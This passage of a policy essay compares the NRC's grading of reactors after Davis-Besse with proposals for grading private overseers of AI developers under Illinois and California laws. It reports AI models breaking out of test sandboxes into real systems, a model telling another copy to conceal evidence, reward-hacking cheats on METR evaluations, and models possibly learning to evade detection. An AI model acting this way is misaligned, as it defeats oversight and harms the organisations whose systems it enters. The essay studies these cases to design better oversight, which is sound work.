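Staffing may matter as much as hours. Resident inspectors are to take over some work from the regional specialists, and the commissioners ordered extra training for them. At Davis-Besse the residents saw most of the signs, and the specialists who might have understood them worked elsewhere. The NRC's self-assessment for 2025 found that seven resident offices had fallen below 90 percent staffing, though this was better than in earlier years. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency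 was losing its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The law firm Morgan Lewis expected the new procedures in the next inspection cycle and noted that the commissioners also wanted regional inspectors ready to work on licensing (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

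The NRC may also get less outside advice. In November 2026 it published a rule to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had pressed for changes to the indicators two decades earlier. The committee would lose its power to recommend new rules and to require an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule was to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections by 17 December.

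In December 2028, NRC staff plan to finish a review of whether the inspection changes worked. The commissioners also ordered a wider assessment of the combined effect of the executive order's reforms, due within 24 months of the final reactor rules. They said staff could readjust the inspection programme if staff saw a significant decline in safety performance. To detect a slow decline like the one at Davis-Besse, staff would have to rely on a smaller inspection programme and a leakage indicator that probably still leaves out unidentified leakage.

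## Proposals to grade private overseers of AI by results, 2019 to 2026

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process gave colour grades to power plants but not to the NRC itself. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would also grade the overseers. Private organisations would check AI developers, and a government would judge those organisations by their results and dismiss the ones that did badly.

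Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield called this arrangement a regulatory market. They described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), written in 2019, and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

### How a regulatory market would work

A government first uses its ordinary public procedures to set the "outcomes" it wants regulation to achieve, either as numbers or as general principles. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit bodies. Each regulated business chooses one of them and pays for its services.

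Each private regulator writes its own technical requirements and checks its clients directly, while the government checks the regulators. To get and keep a licence, a regulator has to show that its approach achieves the required outcomes.

Clark and Hadfield wanted more innovation in regulation and expected a market to attract the people and money for it. Their 2023 paper gives two examples of outcomes a government could set. In banking, the outcome could be a threshold for consumers' access to credit. For road safety, it could be a principle, such as maintaining public confidence.

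In the banking example, with invented numbers, a government might require that 80 percent of creditworthy applicants get a loan and let each regulator choose its own method. Regulator A monitors its banks' lending software continuously, and regulator B reviews a sample of files twice a year. The government measures lending at each regulator's banks and finds 84 percent for A and 76 percent for B, so B has missed the target and could lose its licence.

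Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that this approach is demanding for the government. The government needs enough technical expertise to measure what the private regulators achieve, and the regulators must believe that it would take away a licence.

### Three levels of grading

A regulatory market has three levels, and a measurement taken at one of them may reveal little about another.

| Level | In a regulatory market for AI | At Davis-Besse |
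|---|---|---|
| The party being checked | AI developer | FirstEnergy, which ran the plant |
| The overseer | Licensed private regulator | NRC |
| The body that grades the overseer | Government | Closest equivalents: Congress, with GAO as its auditor, and the NRC's Inspector General |

The colours at Davis-Besse covered only the plant. GAO judged the NRC separately, after workers had found the hole.

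A developer may have a good record because it is careful or lucky, or because its overseer missed a problem. The overseer also produces much of the evidence about the developer, so a government that graded overseers by simply adding up their developers' grades would be relying largely on the overseers' own evidence.

### What the laws of 2026 provide

Illinois and California both passed laws on private overseers of AI in 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

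| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises the overseer | The state's Government Operations Agency, by designation | The same agency, by registration | No state body; the developer picks its auditor |
| What the overseer reports | Each year, to the agency and the legislature: its methods, and changes in its governance and funding | To the agency: its credentials and procedures. To the audited company: the results | To the developer: the results, which the developer publishes with redactions |
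| Who judges the overseer | The agency, which can suspend or end the designation | The agency, which can strike it off the register | Nobody named in the act |
| Must developers use one? | No | The law creates no duty to have an audit, but bars unregistered auditors from 2029 | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Numerical target for the overseer | None | None | None |

The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its application rules and its criteria for designation. Applicants will propose the benchmarks and metrics they intend to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, and those must cover six grounds:

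- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misstatements in its application, reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list does not include harm from a system that the IVO had approved. The agency might treat repeated cases as a sign of incompetence, but it does not have to count them, and the IVO does not have to mention them in its annual report.

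Earlier versions came closer to judging overseers by results. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 bill had the Attorney General designate overseers for three years at a time. Each had to present a plan ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. The plan had to address dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that acted autonomously. The overseer also had to withdraw certificates from models that fell short and report each year on whether existing safeguards were adequate. An analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses names Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, as the source of the bill.

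A later version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The final act contains neither the commission nor the standards.

AB 1405 is mostly about auditors' honesty and independence. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI. An auditor files its operating procedure with the state, along with its grounds for any claim that its methods are accurate. Its report to the client must list deficiencies and any material gaps in the evidence available to it, which lets a reader tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does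 not routinely require anyone to send it to the state.

Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may then investigate. The agency must warn an auditor and give it a chance to correct the problem before removing it from the register. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's Board of Accountancy.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million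 for each later one.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance only with the section on risk plans. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would therefore look at the developer's procedures for handling incidents, but would not necessarily check whether it had reported them all. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering all the developer's obligations under the act.

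The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, but it needs no licence, and the act sets no penalty for a bad audit. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and it sends the state a redacted copy of the report. An official would therefore have little evidence for comparing two auditors' work.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

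### Measures that could grade an overseer

These laws and proposals mention things a government could measure. The laws do not use any of them to grade overseers, so the calculations in the last column are only illustrations.

| Measure | Who proposes or collects it | What it describes directly | How it could grade an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social outcomes, such as access to credit | Clark and Hadfield | The overseer's clients | Average result across its clients, compared with the government's threshold |
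| Incidents | Illinois, through mandatory reports | The developer | Incidents at its clients ÷ years of model use |
| Evaluation results | California, where IVOs propose their own tests | The AI system | Approved systems that fail an official retest ÷ approved systems retested |
| Capability thresholds crossed | Illinois, where developers set the thresholds | The AI model | Crossings with safeguards already in place ÷ all crossings |
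| Audit findings | Illinois and California's AB 1405 | The developer's controls | Deficiencies that clients fix by the next audit ÷ deficiencies found |

**Incidents.** Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The act defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
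- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth can occur without harming anyone or anything. If thieves copied a model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count.

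From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on these incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, so legislators will not be able to tell which auditor's client had an incident. Officials at the agency could, because they will know which developer reported it and which auditor that developer had hired. If an auditor had three clients, each running four models for a year, and one incident occurred, the auditor's rate would be 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08 incidents per model per year.

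**Evaluation results** are the most direct measure of an overseer in the table, because they compare the overseer's judgement with somebody else's. If an official body retested 20 systems that an overseer had approved and 2 failed, the overseer's false approval rate would be 10 percent. This measure also costs the most, since the government would need its own testers.

A single average could also mislead, because an overseer that took mostly difficult cases, such as AI that screens job applicants, could look worse than one that took easy ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) recommends that an independent verification organization's finding apply only to a defined service under stated conditions, and never to a developer or a family of models in general. In the paper's example, a company uses one model both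 to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may need an evaluation.

**Capability thresholds.** Under the Illinois act, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and it may use several tiers of thresholds. Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the model, so counting crossings would not grade the overseer. Checking whether safeguards were ready each time a model crossed one would be more useful. But the developer writes the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

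**Audit findings.** An Illinois auditor must describe any material deviations from the rules. A report with none could mean that the company is well run or that the auditor is lax. Grading auditors by the share of deficiencies that their clients fix would avoid some of this ambiguity, although an auditor could raise its score by choosing to report deficiencies that are easy to fix.

### Competing to be lenient

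Developers choose and pay their overseers, so an overseer that demands less of them may win more clients. Clark and Hadfield answered that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence. They would compete instead on things like price and convenience.

The answer is sound if the government can tell when an overseer has failed to achieve a required outcome. California's laws don't set any required outcomes, so for now the state's agency can remove an overseer for dishonesty or incompetence, but it has no agreed way to show that one that looks diligent is too easy on its clients.

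The paper *Both eyes open* (2023) models such markets as a game between two populations, AI companies and private regulators, with one government setting the regulators' incentives. It argues that incentives that keep regulators vigilant help the market improve safety. The model assumes that the government can make every company that deploys advanced AI work with at least one regulator. Illinois has that power over the largest developers, but SB 813 expressly allows developers to use no IVO.

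The paper also raises the question of how many private regulators there would be, and whether existing institutions would divide up the market. If only two or three organisations could do the work, a government might hesitate to carry out a threat to remove one's licence, since its clients would have few places to go.

Legislators have mostly relied on rules about money and jobs. SB 813 and the Illinois act both forbid payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bans this only while the person is working on the audit. These rules don't prevent a developer in Illinois from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

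One change to SB 813 did reduce the reward for leniency. Under the 2025 version, a developer whose model had a certificate would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care if the model injured someone, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for the easiest certificate. The final act only allows a court to consider an audit as relevant evidence. The change also removed a major reason to hire an IVO.

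### Too few events to measure

Catastrophes are rare, which makes them a poor basis for grading. Suppose each client of a careful overseer has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, and each client of a lax one has a 3 percent chance. Both overseers have five clients, which over five years gives 25 client-years. The chance of a clean record is:

- careful overseer: 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78, or 78 percent;
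- lax overseer: 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47, or 47 percent.

An official who began by giving the overseer a 50 percent chance of being careful would raise that to only 62 percent after five clean years (0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.47)). Reaching 95 percent would take about 29 clean years.

Clark and Hadfield's scheme partly allows for this, since an outcome can be a principle instead of a number. Officials would not have to wait for a disaster to ask whether an overseer had maintained public confidence. But they would be relying on judgement again, and an overseer could more easily dispute the loss of its licence.

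The November 2026 paper on IVOs notes that a single check goes out of date as a system changes. It recommends that verification continue after deployment, drawing on incidents and real-world use, which would provide more data. Counting smaller incidents helps a great deal. If doing so raised the annual chances in the example from 1 and 3 percent to 10 and 30 percent, a single clean year would raise the official's confidence from 50 to about 56 percent, rather than to about 50.5 percent.

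This works only if both overseers' clients report small incidents equally well. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are hard to hide, but minor failures may come to light only if someone looks for them, and a careful overseer would probably find more.

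## What Davis-Besse implies for grading AI oversight by indicators

Researchers on AI governance often look to nuclear regulation for a model, and they mostly borrow its use of inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, citing the resident inspectors whom the NRC has stationed at every American plant since 1978. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also cites nuclear oversight, suggests giving auditors at least an ordinary employee's access to information as a low-tech way to monitor a developer continuously.

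Two AI companies have already tried something similar. In March 2026 one staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes both visits and recommends making such access continuous. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host independent evaluators.

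Other research covers the nuclear industry's own institutions. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four of their eight lessons for AI industry bodies from nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections now also affect plants' premiums at the industry's mutual insurer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that work on domestic safety regulation is fairly new and quite optimistic about building AI rules on proven frameworks.

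None of these authors seems to discuss Davis-Besse or the NRC's colour grades. The comparison below is inferred from the two records, and its design rules are untested. Davis-Besse also complicates borrowing from nuclear regulation, because the plant had resident inspectors on site throughout, and they saw most of the signs.

### Would the blind spots recur?

A government that graded private overseers of AI would probably count things such as audits completed, deficiencies fixed and incidents at the overseers' clients. Those counts could miss problems in most of the same ways that the NRC's grades missed the corrosion.

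The licence limit at Davis-Besse was 40 times the estimated leak from nozzle 3, and the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident also sets a high threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests in which they were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that provided the environment had left it connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

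If Illinois had graded Anthropic's auditor by the number of incidents, as the state's act defines them, the three break-ins would probably not have counted. Nobody stole the model's weights or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic reported no deliberate attempt to escape the test.

A grade can also depend on a counting rule. The Davis-Besse leakage indicator could stay green because the industry guideline counted only identified leakage. Measures of AI models can be just as sensitive to counting rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

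METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column below adds invented thresholds, with white above 40 hours and yellow above 160.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Colour under the invented thresholds |
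|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Green |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | White |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests | Yellow |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A grader who had to publish a colour every quarter would have to settle on a number, and whoever chose the counting rule would in effect choose the colour. That choice would also affect the overseer's grade if the government asked whether the overseer had made its client add safeguards once a model passed a threshold.

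The estimate also covers only the cheating that METR detected. A model that hid its cheating better would score a longer time horizon and appear better behaved. METR said that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. Davis-Besse had a simpler version of this problem. Staff moved the radiation monitors' air intakes to reduce clogging, which may have made the monitors worse at detecting leaks.

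No NRC indicator measured the steel of the vessel head. An AI company's indicators could similarly miss a decline in people's understanding of what their AI systems have built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The paper notes that the companies publish figures on productivity and on how often staff step in, but none on whether staff understand the work. If an overseer reported the share of code changes that a person had approved, the figure could stay at 100 percent while the approvers understood less every quarter.

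Overseers of AI also depend on what developers give them. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol used access, questionnaire answers and incident reports that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR wrote that this review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. It also wrote that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Charnock and colleagues report that during the later visit to OpenAI, investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

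Anthropic and its partner had a more ordinary failure of trust, since neither knew that the test environment was open to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks before testing would have helped. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had similarly relied on an assurance from an owners' group that plants would promptly repair leaking flanges.

Anthropic also had signs of its incidents on file for some time before it found them. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. Cracks at Oconee had similarly led to the discovery at Davis-Besse. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. But in all four test runs that affected one of them, the model eventually identified the target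 as real in its written reasoning, so anyone who had read those transcripts could have raised the alarm.

If a government had graded Anthropic's overseers at the end of June, an honest incident count would have been zero, because nobody knew that at least one breach had already happened.

Each company could also explain its case separately. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, which was reasonable on the evidence it gave. But in August, reports described a similar incident during testing at Meta. Someone responsible for all three companies would have had more reason than any one of them to ask whether the industry's test environments were safe.

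The attention loop, in which good grades lead to less scrutiny and so to more good grades, might be stronger for AI than it was at the NRC. Embedded assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues warn that the assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to reputational and legal risk while shielding those that refuse. Anthropic had three incidents to report because it reviewed 141,006 test runs. A developer that reviewed no runs would have no incidents to report, and its overseer's record would look better.

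### Where the analogy weakens

The NRC had decades of data on about a hundred similar reactors, and it used that data to set some thresholds so that about 95 percent of plants would be green. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that compares AI with nuclear power and finance, counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. The NRC's method cannot work with so few companies, because 5 percent of them is less than one company.

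The essay also notes that nuclear regulators broadly agree on core damage frequency as a measure of risk, while there is no agreed way to measure an AI model's safety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons with medicine and aviation. AI capability changes quickly, so an audit before release has a moving target, and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards.

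AI incidents can also happen much faster than the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which went on for at least four years, long enough for several inspections to have caught it. One of Anthropic's incidents exposed outside systems for about an hour and affected 15 of them. A quarterly indicator can help find the weakness behind such an event, for example an unchecked test environment, but it will not stop the event itself.

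At a nuclear plant only people can learn to keep an indicator green, because boric acid does not react to measurement, but at an AI company the system under test might learn it too. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

AI overseers have one large advantage over the staff at Davis-Besse, who could examine the vessel head only when the reactor was shut down, and then only through small holes. AI developers can search records of past tests at any time, and Anthropic found in about a day what it had missed for three months.

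The search worked because the reviewers knew what to look for. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the incidents, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had the following chance of seeing at least one of the six:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent.

That person would have had to read about 15,400 runs to have an even chance. Anthropic's reviewers instead looked for evidence that a model had reached the internet.

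Records can also go unread. The quality auditors at Davis-Besse never watched the tapes of the vessel head. A larger difficulty with AI is that there are too many records for people to read. METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the analysis at OpenAI to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### A minimum of inspection that good grades cannot reduce

A minimum of inspection, part of it chosen at random, would weaken the attention loop.

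Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" for AI developers. Independent auditors choose a piece of a developer's research, and the people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until it has corrected the problem.

The authors calculated how many randomly chosen audits would give a good chance of at least one failure. If the audits are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the share of work that would fail an audit and *n* is the number of audits. The last row of the table extends their figures.

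| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50 percent chance | Audits for a 90 percent chance | Audits for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The authors suggest limiting each meeting to, for example, 90 minutes. Meetings would then take up to 25.5 hours a quarter for 17 audits and up to 135 hours for 90, and preparation would probably take much longer. The method takes little time to find a widespread loss of understanding, but a great deal to find one bad component in a hundred.

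Qualified evaluators are scarce, and sending them to a company with a clean record takes them away from one in trouble. The authors partly answer this objection by making only some of the audits random and letting auditors choose the rest. After some preparation, auditors may decide that a piece of work does not need a meeting, unless it was selected at random.

Davis-Besse raises a harder objection to a minimum number of inspection hours, because the NRC's baseline inspection was also a minimum, and it missed the corrosion. In 2026 the NRC lowered that minimum for all plants, partly because their results had been good. So a fixed number of hours is not enough. The random selection of work to inspect has to cover everything a developer does, including the parts that everyone thinks are safe, and a run of good results should not by itself be a reason to cut the hours.

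The same arithmetic applies when a government checks an overseer by retesting systems that it approved. If 5 percent of the approvals were wrong, 90 retests would almost certainly reveal at least one wrong approval, but a small overseer might not approve 90 systems in several years. With 20 retests, the chance of finding one falls to 64 percent.

### A register of open anomalies

The NRC's grades did not take into account open anomalies, which are recorded signs that nobody had explained or corrected. A joint NRC and industry group later rejected an indicator for uncorrected leaks as probably not feasible.

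The nearest proposal for AI comes from Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would then publish its plans and report on its progress. These reports would expose the developer's delays, but an evaluator can make a recommendation only after working out what is wrong. At Davis-Besse, nobody could have recommended repairing nozzle 3 in 1999, although the laboratory had already identified the rust on the filters.

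A register would therefore begin one step earlier. Each entry would record when the sign first appeared, how many times it had come back and the explanations offered so far. To protect trade secrets, the overseer could publish only the number of open entries and the age of the oldest.

Grading an overseer on its register of anomalies might lead people to record fewer of them. Staff at Davis-Besse sometimes kept quiet about problems because whoever reported one often got the job of fixing it, and a grade based on the number of entries would give a whole company the same motive. The grade should therefore depend on the age of the entries, not their number. If an outside inspector finds a serious anomaly missing from the register, that should lower the grade more than an old entry would.

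Staff might also close entries with a weak explanation, as they did at Davis-Besse with the 1996 report on boric acid. Someone outside the responsible team should have to confirm the explanation before an entry closes. If the sign comes back, the old entry should reopen with its original date.

The work would be substantial but probably manageable. Suppose one developer records 200 anomalies a year and 1 in 20 remains unexplained after six months. Investigating those 10 at 10 working days each would take 100 days, about half of one person's year. These figures are invented, and a developer with thousands of agents could record far more anomalies. Grouping anomalies with the same apparent cause would help, though a wrong grouping could hide a serious one.

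### Thresholds that follow harm, and change on a schedule

A grader of AI oversight could set thresholds at the earliest point where harm becomes possible, rather than borrow a licence limit as the NRC did for leakage. For a test environment, that might be any contact with a system outside the test, even if nobody suffered a loss. By this standard, all three of Anthropic's incidents would have counted once somebody found them.

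Setting such thresholds requires some idea of how harm happens, and for AI nobody has the equivalent of a reactor risk model. Some researchers doubt that numerical limits can work at all. Bodkin and colleagues quote one researcher from a survey of 25: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. This is a serious objection to using a threshold as proof of safety, but it matters less if crossing the threshold only triggers an investigation.

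Thresholds also go out of date, so a grader should review them on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. The nuclear industry called this "ratcheting" in 2005, and companies do need to know what standard they must meet. The grader could keep the tolerated harm constant and change only the number that represents it. If a new kind of model can do more damage with the same access, the limit on access should fall. Green results from different years would then not mean quite the same thing, but the grader could partly correct for this by recalculating the previous year's results under the new threshold.

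Sometimes there will be no usable number. The NRC rates an indicator gray when it does not trust the data, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good case for that rating. A gray rating should lead to an inspection, since otherwise a developer could benefit from being hard to measure.

Somebody other than the developers also has to decide when a measure has stopped working. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for American federal rules, argues against leaving that judgement to the developers alone. It would require them to make quarterly disclosures to the federal government based on auditable metrics and to disclose any material change within four business days, though the data would still come from the developers.

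### Data that the graded party does not supply

Overseers and their clients both have a reason to prefer good news, so the government needs some evidence from neither of them.

Reports from victims are one possible source of evidence, but they would have failed in the Anthropic case because the two organisations the company reached had not detected anything. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records. A government grader would have to draw its own sample from the raw records and search it with its own questions, without relying on the developer's or the overseer's summary.

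This would take a lot of people. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. Teams of that size at five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people with scarce skills. A team that only checked the overseers' work could be much smaller.

Developers may object that outside evaluators would take trade secrets with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Evaluators would still not be fully independent, because the developer decides what its systems record. An inspector who finds that a record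 does not exist should note the gap on the register.

### Someone responsible for combining weak signs

At Davis-Besse, nobody was responsible for putting the weak signs together. In AI oversight, one official or small team should be able to read all the overseers' registers and order an investigation even if every grade is green.

The person would not set the grades. This keeps the benefit of a published standard while allowing a well-informed suspicion to be followed up. Under the NRC's weaker arrangement, a regional manager could ask for an exception to the normal response but had to justify it.

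The main objection to letting an official open an investigation is that it brings back the discretion that indicators were supposed to limit. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* supports giving officials wide powers over AI companies only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim is important enough to outweigh the risk of such discretion. An official who could only open an investigation would have less power than the supervisors in that proposal, who have both discretion and powers to gather information. The official should record why an investigation did or did not go ahead. The NRC failed to record its reasons for its 2001 decision about Davis-Besse.

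Confidentiality would be another difficulty, since the official would see the weaknesses of competing companies. The nuclear industry accepted something like this when its operators let the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspect their plants. But collecting knowledge centrally did not protect Davis-Besse, where the institute's documents on boric acid had not stopped the leaks. Whoever combines the signs must therefore also be able to order an inspection.

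### Six green quarters, with and without the register

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer checks three AI developers. The government rates the overseer green each quarter if it completes at least 90 percent of its audits on time, the developers fix at least 80 percent of the deficiencies it finds, and no developer has a serious incident.

One month into the first quarter, staff at one client notice activity that should not be possible from a test environment. They blame a faulty log. The activity returns every quarter, and each time the overseer accepts a plausible explanation from the client. The cause is a gap in the environment's isolation that has not yet harmed anyone.

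With the register, an overseer is rated white if an anomaly is more than 6 months old and yellow if one is more than 12 months old. If the sign comes back, its entry keeps the original date.

| Quarter | Audits on time | Deficiencies fixed | Serious incidents | Grade without the register | Open anomalies | Age of the oldest | Grade with the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 0 | Green | 4 | 2 months | Green |
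| 2 | 94% | 85% | 0 | Green | 5 | 5 months | Green |
| 3 | 97% | 90% | 0 | Green | 4 | 8 months | White |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 0 | Green | 6 | 11 months | White |
| 5 | 98% | 91% | 0 | Green | 5 | 14 months | Yellow |
| 6 | 96% | 89% | 0 | Green | 5 | 17 months | Yellow |

The register gives the government a reason to investigate after nine months. Without it, the overseer would have a perfect record for a year and a half. The number of open anomalies hardly changes, because others open and close, so a grade based only on that number would also miss the problem.

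Whether this works depends on the rule for closing entries. If the client could close the entry after each explanation and open a new one when the activity returned, the open entry's age might be only two months at the end of every quarter. The register would then be green for six quarters in a row, and the overseer's grade would look even more convincing.

Under the same rule, an entry for the leakage that remained at Davis-Besse after the May 1999 repairs would have turned white that November. About five months later, workers opened the reactor and found some 15 gallons of boric acid on the rim of its head. An inspector assigned to explain the leak could have been there to see it. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because it was easy to choose a six-month limit knowing the outcome. The inspector also might not have asked for the head to be cleaned and examined properly.

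### What indicators do better than judgement

Several of these rules rely on people's judgement, and people rated Davis-Besse highly even before the colour grades existed. Indicators did pick out the watch-list plants in the NRC's early tests, and a published number is harder to soften for a friendly company than an inspector's opinion. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that supervision can make regulators more likely to favour the companies they oversee, because supervisors have so much discretion and spend so much time with company staff. It also argues that companies can game predictable reports more easily. A government grading overseers has both problems, since an overseer might be too friendly with its client, and the client might be gaming the reports.

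The Anthropic case does not support relying on unaided judgement either. Skilled people at two organisations had access to the transcripts for months and missed the breaches, which a systematic search found within a day. A regular count of test runs with unexpected internet access would have been an excellent indicator, but no one thought of it before April.

The best indicators for AI overseers would probably track events that are hard to overlook or reinterpret, such as reactor scrams. They could record whether an audit took place, how many days a developer took to correct a fault, and how often a monitoring system was out of service. Anyone at Davis-Besse could have counted the radiation monitor outages, but the NRC had no indicator for them.
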